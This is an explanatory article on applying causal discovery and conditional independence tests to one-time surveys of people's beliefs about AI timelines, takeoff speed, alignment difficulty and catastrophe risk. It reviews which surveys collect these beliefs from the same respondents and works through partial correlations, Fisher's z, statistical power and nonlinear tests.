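# Conditional independence tests and causal discovery on one-time surveys of beliefs about AI

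## What can a pattern of correlated beliefs about AI reveal about its causes?

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers which causes could have produced the patterns in a set of data. Much of it relies on conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still statistically related when certain others are held fixed. Psychologists now apply such methods to questionnaire answers. Beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are a promising subject for these methods because they seem to be correlated. People who expect very capable AI within a few years often also expect it to improve abruptly once it arrives, think it will be hard to control, and assign a high probability to disaster. People may hold these beliefs together because one is a reason to accept the next, or because all of them have a common cause, such as temperament or social circle.

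The evidence that certain beliefs about AI go together is patchier than is often assumed. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or its control of its future) gave the year by which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. They also gave a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.25 between the two answers. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Respondents who gave earlier dates therefore tended to give higher risks, but the tendency was weak.

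In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts (2022) listed nine questions that bear on AI catastrophe and reported a "vague impression" that many people's answers to them go together. He spot-checked three pairs of answers from a large survey of machine learning researchers, and they did not look correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), however, found two clusters of correlated opinions among 111 AI experts. The correlations may well be stronger among people who have thought about AI risk for years than among those who first meet the questions in a survey.

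### Four beliefs and their coding

Four beliefs are enough to state the problem:

- **T, timelines:** how soon a respondent expects advanced AI. The summit survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. An earlier date counts as a higher T.
- **K, takeoff:** how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff counts as a higher K.
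- **A, alignment difficulty:** how hard it is to build an AI system that pursues the goals its makers intend. Heninger's list splits this into narrower questions, such as how hard it is to teach an AI a value system. Harder counts as higher.
- **D, catastrophe:** the probability of a catastrophe, often written p(doom). Some surveys mean extinction alone, while the summit survey added permanent disempowerment. A more probable catastrophe counts as a higher D.

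With this coding, a higher value always represents a more worrying belief, so a positive correlation means that worrying beliefs tend to occur together. The summit survey's correlation of −0.25 becomes +0.25 because the survey used the calendar year, and later years correspond to lower values of T.

Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they record each respondent's answers once. Any evidence such a survey provides about why the beliefs are correlated must therefore come from comparisons between people.

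### The rival explanations as graphs

Heninger started from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet), though they might be expected to welcome another remedy. He guessed that each expert first forms an overall view of how bad the situation is, then answers every specific question based on this "general factor of doom". To test this, he proposed asking questions with no obvious connection to each other, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with a degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If even those answers correlated, a general factor would be the likely reason.

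In the LessWrong discussion of *Against a General Factor of Doom*, one commenter proposed that the climate experts already favour cutting emissions and see geoengineering as a competing policy. Another objected that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) *should* correlate strongly, because if AI comes soon and improves fast, the world has less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. Someone who reasons this way will hold correlated beliefs without being generally pessimistic.

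We can compare such stories by expressing each as a causal graph, which has consequences for the data. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* defines X → Y to mean that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y, whereas intervening on Y does not change X. K → A therefore means that if something changed people's views on takeoff speed (K) and directly affected nothing else, their views on alignment difficulty (A) would change as well.

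**A shared disposition.** In this graph, an unmeasured trait, outlook or social influence, U, has arrows to each of T, K, A and D, and there are no arrows among those four. A 2022 tournament provides some evidence for a shared cause. Experts and forecasters with good track records estimated the risks from AI, engineered or natural disease, and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in its announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reported that the estimates were highly correlated across topics. It is hard to derive a view about nuclear war from a view about AI takeoff, so a broader outlook seems the more natural explanation, though people's habits in using a probability scale could produce the same pattern. One commenter on the announcement suggested two personality traits, openness and neuroticism, as explanations.

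The disposition U can be rational. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter described a view of AGI as an "attractor state" into which current research will fall by default and with little warning. That view makes short timelines, fast takeoff, hard alignment and poor coordination all more plausible. If a survey does not ask about it, the view takes the place of U in the graph, just as a gloomy temperament would.

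In **belief-to-belief inference**, the arrows run among the four beliefs. A simple version is K → A → D. A person who expects a fast takeoff concludes that there will be no time to find and repair failures, so alignment is hard, and therefore catastrophe is likely. T could also have its own arrow to A or D.

**Reasoning back from D.** Someone may start with a sense that AI will end badly and adjust the premises to fit. The arrows then run from D to T, K and A. Heninger's phrase covers both this graph and the one with a shared disposition, since he left open whether people's doominess comes from thinking about one specific question or from a general optimism or pessimism. The two graphs differ because the questionnaire measures D but not U, the shared disposition.

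Heninger also thought people should answer the specific questions independently, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then arrive at p(doom). The graph for this process has arrows from T, K and A into D and none between T, K and A. Each premise would therefore correlate with D but not with the other premises.

The correlations among real respondents' beliefs probably have a mixture of causes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. It traces part of the gap to beliefs that can serve as premises, about how long AI will take to surpass humans in every relevant domain and how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction. It traces another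 part to outlooks that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the record of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones. Participants also expected to learn a good deal from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this more likely reflected respect for peers' information than conformity. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how much each cause contributes, but it makes a causal graph with only one kind of arrow hard to believe.

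All these arrows describe what makes people hold beliefs, not what would bring about a catastrophe. A disaster cannot cause the fast takeoff that led to it, but expecting a disaster could make someone expect a fast takeoff (D → K). The strength and even the sign of a link also depend on which arguments respondents accept, whether or not those arguments are right. Heninger understood the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to hold that short timelines and fast takeoff are anti-correlated. One reason sometimes given is that a slow takeoff speeds up research and so brings AGI nearer. A respondent persuaded by this would lower T when raising K. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread accepted the mechanism but judged that other considerations outweigh it, and a respondent persuaded by that view would raise both.

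### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other, and dependent if it does. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once the third is known, knowing one of them does not help predict the other. *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* uses the old example of storks. Places with more storks have more newborn babies, but economic development accounts for the association. Among places at the same level of development, the number of storks does not help predict the number of babies.

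*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes three small patterns in causal graphs that determine whether variables are dependent or independent. In a chain, X → Z → Y, the effect of X on Y passes through Z. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z causes both X and Y. In both patterns, X and Y are dependent but become independent when we condition on Z, which means comparing only cases with the same value of Z. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y both cause Z. They are independent, but conditioning on Z makes them dependent.

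A collider is a common effect of two variables. When we know that effect has occurred, ruling out one cause makes the other more likely. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* explains this with a lawn. A sprinkler comes on at random, so knowing whether it is on doesn't help predict whether it is raining. Either the sprinkler or rain will wet the grass. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained.

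For larger graphs the three patterns combine into a single rule, d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* gives it in steps that come to this:

1. List every path between X and Y. A path is any run of arrows that joins them, regardless of which way the arrows point.
2. A path is blocked if it passes through the middle of a chain or fork and one has conditioned on that middle variable.
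3. A path is also blocked if it passes through a collider, unless one has conditioned on the collider or on one of its effects further down the arrows.
4. If every path is blocked, the graph implies that X and Y are independent given the variables conditioned on.

In the lawn example, the only path from sprinkler to rain runs through a collider, wet grass, and is blocked until someone learns whether the grass is wet. Learning whether someone's shoes are muddy would also unblock the path, because muddy shoes are an effect of the wet grass.

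In the graph K → A → D, the only path from K to D runs through A. Conditioning on A blocks that path, so K and D must be independent given A. Among people who think alignment equally hard, those who expect a fast takeoff should be no more pessimistic than those who expect a slow one. If a shared disposition U causes both beliefs instead, the path from K to D is the fork K ← U → D. A is not on that path, so K and D stay dependent after conditioning on A. Only conditioning on U, which has not been measured, would make them independent.

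An invented example with 1,000 respondents, whose answers are either high or low, shows roughly the sizes involved. In the chain population, half the people have a high K. A is high in 80% of people with a high K and 20% of those with a low K, and D depends on A in the same proportions. In the other population, half the people have a gloomy disposition, and each belief is independently high in 80% of the gloomy people and 20% of the rest.

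| Share with a high D among people with | Chain K → A → D | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| high K | 340 of 500 (68%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| low K | 160 of 500 (32%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |
| high A and high K | 320 of 400 (80%) | 260 of 340 (76%) |
| high A and low K | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| low A and high K | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| low A and low K | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 340 (24%) |

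The raw association between K and D is the same in both populations. Among respondents with the same A, it disappears in the chain but remains under the shared disposition, because A is only a rough indicator of gloom and K provides more information about it. A respondent with a high A and a high K is very probably gloomy, while one with a high A and a low K may just as easily not be.

This contrast is the central idea behind using conditional independence tests on beliefs, and procedures such as the PC algorithm apply it systematically to many variables at once. It has limits even with perfect data. An association between K and D that remains given A doesn't prove a disposition, because adding a direct arrow from K to D to the chain would have the same effect. The chain is also unproven when the association disappears, because that pattern, shown in the second column, fits three graphs equally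 well, as the storks example does: two chains in opposite directions and a fork. For example, if people reason from D to A and from A to K, K and D are independent given A, exactly as in the forward chain. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* makes the general point that relationships in observed data typically fit more than one causal structure.

Reasoning back from D directly to each premise is easier to distinguish from the chain K → A → D. It puts D in the middle of a fork, so K and A should be independent given D, which the chain does not imply. Heninger's recommended procedure instead makes D a collider, so premises that are unrelated in the whole population become related among people with a high D. Someone in that group who expects AI late probably has some other reason for alarm, such as a belief that alignment is very hard.

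### What answers collected once leave out

A cross-sectional survey contains neither change over time nor an intervention, either of which would give more direct evidence about the causal arrows. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about AI extinction. The median probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. This shows D changing within a group of people, which a single round of answers cannot show. But the questions covered only the probability, people's confidence in it and the priority the problem deserves. Without answers on takeoff or alignment, we cannot tell whether a premise changed first and D followed. The audience had also chosen to come, and there was no comparison group.

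To intervene on T, researchers would change people's timelines at random and measure their other beliefs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang attempted something close to this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Because the groups were assigned at random, a disposition cannot explain differences between them. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because readers found it more credible than the nearer ones. But worry about jobs is very different from D, and the forecasts hardly changed respondents' own estimates of when the job losses would come, so the experiment can reveal little about how a change in T affects other beliefs. Field had a similar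 problem after randomly assigning experts to one of four short readings on AI, because their opinions changed too little to establish any effect.

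## Which surveys ask the same people about timelines, takeoff, alignment and catastrophe?

To test whether K and D are independent given A, we need each respondent's views on takeoff, alignment and catastrophe. If researchers ask one group about takeoff and another about catastrophe, they can report a median for each question but can't tell how the two beliefs are related. Tests on T, K, A and D together need all four answers from the same respondents, and very few surveys provide them.

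In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was about existential risk from too little technical safety research, and the other was about existential risk from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. His data have two versions of D and nothing on T or K. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covers both T and D, but has only 59 respondents.

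Two larger projects come closer. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, reports the survey's October 2023 round. The other is a monthly panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 and describes in *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

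| Survey | Who answered | When | Number | Beliefs covered | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's survey | People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | 44 | D, in two versions | Anonymised individual answers |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | T, K, A and D, but few people got all four | Anonymised individual answers |
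| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Experts and superforecasters, plus members of the public | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters | T and D in separate months, K indirectly | Group medians and quartiles, summaries of reasoning |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | Attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | T and D | Summary results, including the T–D correlation |

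### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five major AI conferences or in one journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Most of the questions were the same as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026. The 2023 round is therefore the best available source of individual answers on all four beliefs.

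**Timelines (T).** The main timelines question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 usable answers combine to a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group of 774 people estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, although the two definitions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but it means that answers to the two questions are not interchangeable.

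**Takeoff (K).** Each person in this part of the survey got one of three questions:

- 299 people rated the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. Of these, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.
- 298 people gave the probability that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The medians were 20% and 80%.
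- 282 people gave the probability that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, again within two and thirty years of HLMI. The medians were 10% and 60%.

The two-year answers are the natural measure of whether respondents expect a fast takeoff. Someone who gives a high probability for thirty years and a low one for two years expects a large but gradual change.

**Alignment difficulty (A).** Respondents read computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why a highly capable system might pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about. They then rated how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on now, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. Of the 1,274 who rated its difficulty, 57% chose "harder" or "much harder", 30% "as hard", and 13% "easier" or "much easier". This relative scale is an imperfect measure of A, because someone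 who thinks every problem in AI is hard will choose the same middle option as someone who thinks they are all easy.

Nearly all respondents (2,704 people) answered the **catastrophe (D)** question by dividing 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and the outcome had no deadline. This is useful for testing, because a deadline can create part of the correlation between T and D. The summit survey's question was about catastrophe before 2100, so a respondent who expected AGI only after 2100 had to give a low D however dangerous they thought AGI would be.

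Most respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for a general version and for a version limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for a version in which the cause is human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The versions went to different random groups, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that mentioning control brought a particular scenario to mind and raised D. This version is also less suitable for the tests because it builds part of A into the measure of D.

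### Two ways of asking about timelines

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues call these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

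So the framing doubled the typical timeline, presumably without changing what anyone believed. Because it was assigned at random, it cannot make T correlate with D, but it adds noise to T, which makes a real correlation look weaker. An analyst can remove much of this noise by ranking respondents only against others who saw the same framing, so that a high T means expecting HLMI sooner than the rest of that group. The fixed-years group's answers contain no date, but Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, and the date at which the curve crosses 50% can serve as T.

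Ranking also keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the correlation. Some people answered "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. Their combined forecasts hardly depend on this number, but an ordinary correlation would mainly reflect the few people who gave those answers.

### How many people answered all four

To keep the survey short, its designers gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents. If a person's chance of getting one question did not depend on which others they got, we can estimate the overlap by multiplying the fractions. Starting from the 1,714 people with a usable HLMI answer:

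1. A fraction 299/2,778 of all respondents rated the argument for explosive progress, so about 184 of the 1,714 should have done so.
2. A fraction 1,274/2,778 rated the difficulty of alignment, which leaves about 85.
3. A fraction 2,704/2,778 gave a probability for the extremely bad outcome, which leaves about 82.

The question about a dramatic speed-up also gives about 82 people, and the one about vastly superior machines gives 78. Pooling all three brings the total to about 242, but requires treating them as measures of one belief, for example by ranking people within each question and then combining the ranks. The questions' medians differ, so they are not interchangeable. Keeping only one timeline framing would halve these numbers, to about 41 people for a single takeoff question and about 120 for the pool.

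The overlap for any two beliefs is larger, and it varies a great deal:

| Pair of beliefs | Expected number, one takeoff question | Expected number, three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| T and D | 1,668 | 1,668 |
| A and D | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| T and A | 786 | 786 |
| K and D | 291 | 856 |
| T and K | 184 | 542 |
| K and A | 137 | 403 |

All these estimates depend on how the survey assigned questions to people. Grace's *FAQ* describes a series of stages. At each stage, a respondent randomly receives one of several questions or blocks of questions. The draws at different stages are independent, except that each person keeps the same timeline framing throughout. Nobody receives two questions that are alternatives at the same stage. If the takeoff and alignment questions had been alternatives, nobody would have given all four answers. The totals would not rule this out, because 879 people answered a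 takeoff question and 1,274 rated alignment difficulty, which add up to fewer than the survey's 2,778 respondents.

Other totals suggest that the two blocks were not alternatives. The first question in the alignment block had 1,322 respondents, and a question about how much society should prioritise safety research had 1,329. These add up to 2,651, almost exactly the 2,650 people who finished the survey, as we would expect if everyone got either the alignment block or the safety-research block. Pairing the alignment block with a block about worrying scenarios, which had 1,345 respondents, would fit nearly as well. Either way, the takeoff questions would belong to a different stage, and about 82 people would have answered all four questions.

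The individual answers are public, so readers don't have to rely on this reasoning. They can get an exact figure by counting the respondents who gave valid answers on all four topics. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) announced open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing the data. The count should come before any conditional independence tests on these data.

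### Combining answers from different people

With so few complete cases, an analyst could calculate each correlation from everyone who answered that pair of questions and put the results into one correlation matrix. The T–D correlation would then come from about 1,668 people and the K–A correlation from 137. Statisticians call this pairwise deletion, and many programs offer it.

Correlations estimated from different people may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose that K correlates at 0.8 with both A and D. In any single group of people, A and D must then correlate at 0.28 or more. If we estimate the A–D correlation from other people, we might get 0.1 by chance, and no set of respondents could produce all three correlations. The partial correlation between A and D, which is what remains after removing the linear effect of K from both, would then be −1.5, but a correlation can't be below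 −1.

Correlations between beliefs about AI are probably much weaker than 0.8, so a plainly impossible result is unlikely. An unnoticed error is more likely. Testing whether K and D are independent given A requires the K–A correlation, which can be estimated only roughly from 137 people. But the software takes a single sample size. If an analyst enters 1,668, or even an average over the pairs, the test will greatly overstate the precision of its estimates and may show a dependence that is only due to chance.

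A safer method, full-information maximum likelihood, fits a single set of correlations to everyone's answers at once, including those from people who answered only some of the questions. The fitted correlations are always mutually consistent. But if no one had answered both K and A, the data would contain no direct evidence on how those two beliefs relate among people with the same T and D, and the method would have to rely on an assumption.

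The omissions do not bias the results, because a random draw decided who saw which question. The 299 people who rated the argument for explosive progress therefore differ from the other respondents only by chance, and so do the 82 or so of the 2,778 respondents who answered all four questions. If respondents had chosen their own questions, people who find a fast takeoff absurd might have skipped the questions about it, and the K–D correlation would then describe only people who take the idea seriously.

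Some answers are missing for other reasons, which could introduce bias. Grace and colleagues report that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and that 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey. They also discarded timeline answers that made no sense, such as probabilities that fall as more time passes, so people uncomfortable with probabilities may be missing from T more often than others. In the alignment block, 48 fewer people rated the problem's difficulty than its importance. Perhaps some who said it was not a real problem saw no point in rating its difficulty. These losses are small compared with the 85% of researchers who never replied to the invitation, and random assignment of questions doesn't correct for either.

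### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) has the opposite strengths. Its members answer new questions every month, so in principle it can collect many beliefs from the same people. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. The goal stated in the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to learn what these groups believe and why.

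Each monthly wave is a cross-sectional survey, and so far no wave has covered all four beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about T in April and May 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The Institute asked about D in May and June. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the wave of November and December 2025, which was meant to study a possible explosion of capabilities as AI speeds up AI research. But the reported questions concern coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres, which are at best indirect signs of how fast a takeoff someone expects (K). None of the reported results from these three waves concerns the difficulty of alignment.

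An analyst with access to the individual forecasts could match people across waves. Turnover seems manageable, since 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. Changes of mind are a bigger problem. Participants in both waves estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and about a quarter changed their answer by more than one level in the nine months between the two. So a person's answer about K in November may not reflect what they believed when they answered about D in June.

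Some questions also require forecasters to predict the panel's opinion, which may differ from their own. In the first wave, forecasters predicted what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Institute at first reported as the chance of rapid progress. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the Institute changed its wording. Similarly, the 2026 question about AGI asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A forecaster who expects colleagues to be slow to agree will give a later date than their own T.

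The questions about D asked forecasters for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's probability for the period to 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. These answers are direct evidence, which no correlation can provide, that people accept an inference from the speed of progress to catastrophe. They do not show that this inference produced the D people already held, since someone who was gloomy about AI for other reasons could endorse the same argument when prompted by a survey.

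## How does a partial correlation test work?

One way to check whether K and D are independent given A is to compare people with the same A, as in the invented example of 1,000 respondents. But real answers take many values, and sorting a few hundred respondents by A would leave only a handful in each group. A partial correlation avoids the sorting by using straight lines to remove the effect of A from both K and D:

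1. Fit the straight line that best predicts K from A, and subtract each respondent's predicted K from their actual K. The difference, or residual, is positive for someone who expects a faster takeoff than people with that A typically do.
2. Do the same for D.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

The same number follows from the three ordinary correlations:

r(K,D given A) = (r(K,D) − r(K,A) × r(A,D)) / √((1 − r(K,A)²) × (1 − r(A,D)²))

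The product r(K,A) × r(A,D) is the correlation K and D would have if A accounted for all of their association. The numerator subtracts this product from their actual correlation. The denominator corrects for the residuals varying less than the original answers.

If K → A → D is a chain of linear effects with r(K,A) = 0.5 and r(A,D) = 0.5, then r(K,D) = 0.25, because correlations multiply along such a chain. The numerator is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation between K and D given A is zero. If instead a shared disposition correlates at 0.71 with each belief, every pair of beliefs correlates at 0.5, and the same partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33.

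To condition on T as well, an analyst can first compute the partial correlations among K, D and T given A, then put those three numbers into the same formula. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) give the general rule in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*.

With many variables it is quicker to get all the partial correlations at once. Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, explain how to do this from the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of variables varies together. If ω(i,j) is the entry for variables i and j in the inverse of that matrix, their partial correlation given all the other variables is −ω(i,j)/√(ω(i,i) × ω(j,j)). For the chain above, with each belief scaled to a variance of 1, the inverse is:

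| | K | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| **A** | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| **D** | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The entry for K and D is zero, as the three-variable formula predicts. The entry for K and A gives a partial correlation of 0.67/√(1.33 × 1.67), or 0.45, so these two beliefs remain correlated among people with the same D.

### Fisher's z test

Even if K and D are independent given A in the whole population, their partial correlation in a sample will almost never be exactly zero. A test has to judge whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the observed value. The usual one starts with a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

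z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For small correlations, z is nearly the same as r, but z approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − k − 3), where n is the number of respondents and k is the number of variables conditioned on. At the conventional 5% level, an analyst rejects independence if z is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Conditioning on one more variable raises the standard error only as much as losing one respondent would.

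The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders provides a simple case with k = 0. Attendees answered before their summit, and the published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Estimates of existential risk were much more spread out, from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. For the correlation of −0.25 between the two answers, the test goes as follows:

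1. The transformed correlation is z = ½ ln(0.75/1.25) = −0.255.
2. The standard error is 1/√(59 − 0 − 3) = 0.134.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives −1.91, just short of the −1.96 needed to reject independence.
4. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of z, and converting back to correlations, gives a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.01.

The test therefore doesn't reject independence, but this doesn't show that timelines and risk are unrelated among these leaders. The result means only that the data would not be very surprising if the true correlation were zero, and the same is true of many other values. A true correlation of −0.47 would fit the observed figure just as well as zero, and −0.25 would fit about six times better than either.

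Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards fewer. This fits a real link between T and concern about AI, but it comes from the same 59 people, so it is not independent confirmation. The interval also doesn't account for how the summit chose its guests, which can alter the correlation.

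### How many respondents a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of rejecting independence when the variables are dependent. For a true correlation of −0.25, the test had a power of about 48% on the summit survey, so it would miss such a correlation about half the time in surveys of that size.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, which at the 5% level requires about (2.8/z)² + k + 3 respondents, where z is the transformed value of the true partial correlation. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number needed. A partial correlation of 0.25 requires roughly 125 respondents, and one of 0.1 requires roughly 785.

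The table shows the same calculation applied to the summit survey and to the overlaps estimated above for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

| Test | Respondents | Correlation detected with 80% power | Power if the true value is 0.25 | Power if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit survey, T and D | 59 | 0.36 | 48% | 12% |
| Expert survey, two beliefs given the other two, one takeoff question | about 82 | 0.31 | 61% | 14% |
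| The same, with three takeoff questions pooled | about 242 | 0.18 | 98% | 34% |
| Expert survey, T and D | about 1,668 | 0.07 | over 99% | 98% |

A partial correlation of 0.25 would be large for beliefs about AI. If a shared disposition made all four beliefs correlate with each other at 0.25, the partial correlation between any two of them given the other two would be only 0.17. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 280 people. A test on the roughly 82 complete cases would detect it 31% of the time, and a test on the pooled 242 would detect it about 74% of the time. In the smaller sample, the test between K and D would therefore probably be non-significant whether the beliefs form a chain or share a cause.

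To argue *for* independence, an analyst needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every correlation that would matter. If correlations below 0.1 in size are negligible, the 95% interval must fit between −0.1 and 0.1. That takes about 390 respondents, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

### When the relationships are not straight lines

Kalisch and Bühlmann note that a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, two variables can be conditionally dependent even though their partial correlation is zero, or conditionally independent even though it isn't.

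A partial correlation test can miss a real dependence that doesn't follow a straight line. For example, people who expect a very fast takeoff might fear a sudden loss of control, people who expect a very slow one might fear a gradual loss that nobody resists, and people in between might be fairly relaxed. K would then be very useful for predicting D, but the correlation between them could be zero.

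The opposite error is a bigger problem when comparing a chain with a shared disposition. Suppose that K and D are independent given A, and that both depend on A in the same way, staying flat until A reaches its average and then rising steadily. A straight line fits this badly, and the misfit has the same pattern in K as in D. If A is normally distributed and half the variance of each of K and D is independent noise, the partial correlation is 0.21 when it should be zero. A modest shared disposition would produce about the same value, and a larger sample would make the false result more significant.

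A more general test has to look for dependence of any shape. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) restates conditional independence in terms of correlations between functions. K and D are independent given A exactly when every function of K and A that averages zero at each value of A is uncorrelated with every function of D and A that does the same. A partial correlation checks only one such pair of functions, the two residuals.

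Kernel tests check a very large family of functions at once, without the analyst having to list them, by using a kernel, a formula for how similar two respondents' answers are. One of these tests groups respondents with similar values of A and shuffles K and D within each group to estimate how much dependence chance would produce. Another, the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), is guaranteed to have a false rejection rate that approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. But the sample size needed depends on the population, which the analyst doesn't know.

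Shah and Peters propose a simpler alternative, the generalised covariance measure:

1. Predict K from A and D from A with any suitable regression method, including ones that fit curves.
2. Multiply each respondent's two residuals together.
3. Divide the average of these products by its standard error, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

If the curves are reasonably accurate, this test avoids the false alarm in the bent example. It also handles cases where the spread of K and D depends on A, which ordinary partial correlation tests do not. For example, people with extreme views on alignment might vary more in both K and D than people with moderate views, even if K and D are independent given A. The usual standard error is then wrong, but the generalised covariance measure estimates it from the products themselves. Its weakness is that positive and negative dependence can cancel.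 If K and D are positively related among people who think alignment is hard and negatively related among people who think it is easy, the average product may be near zero.

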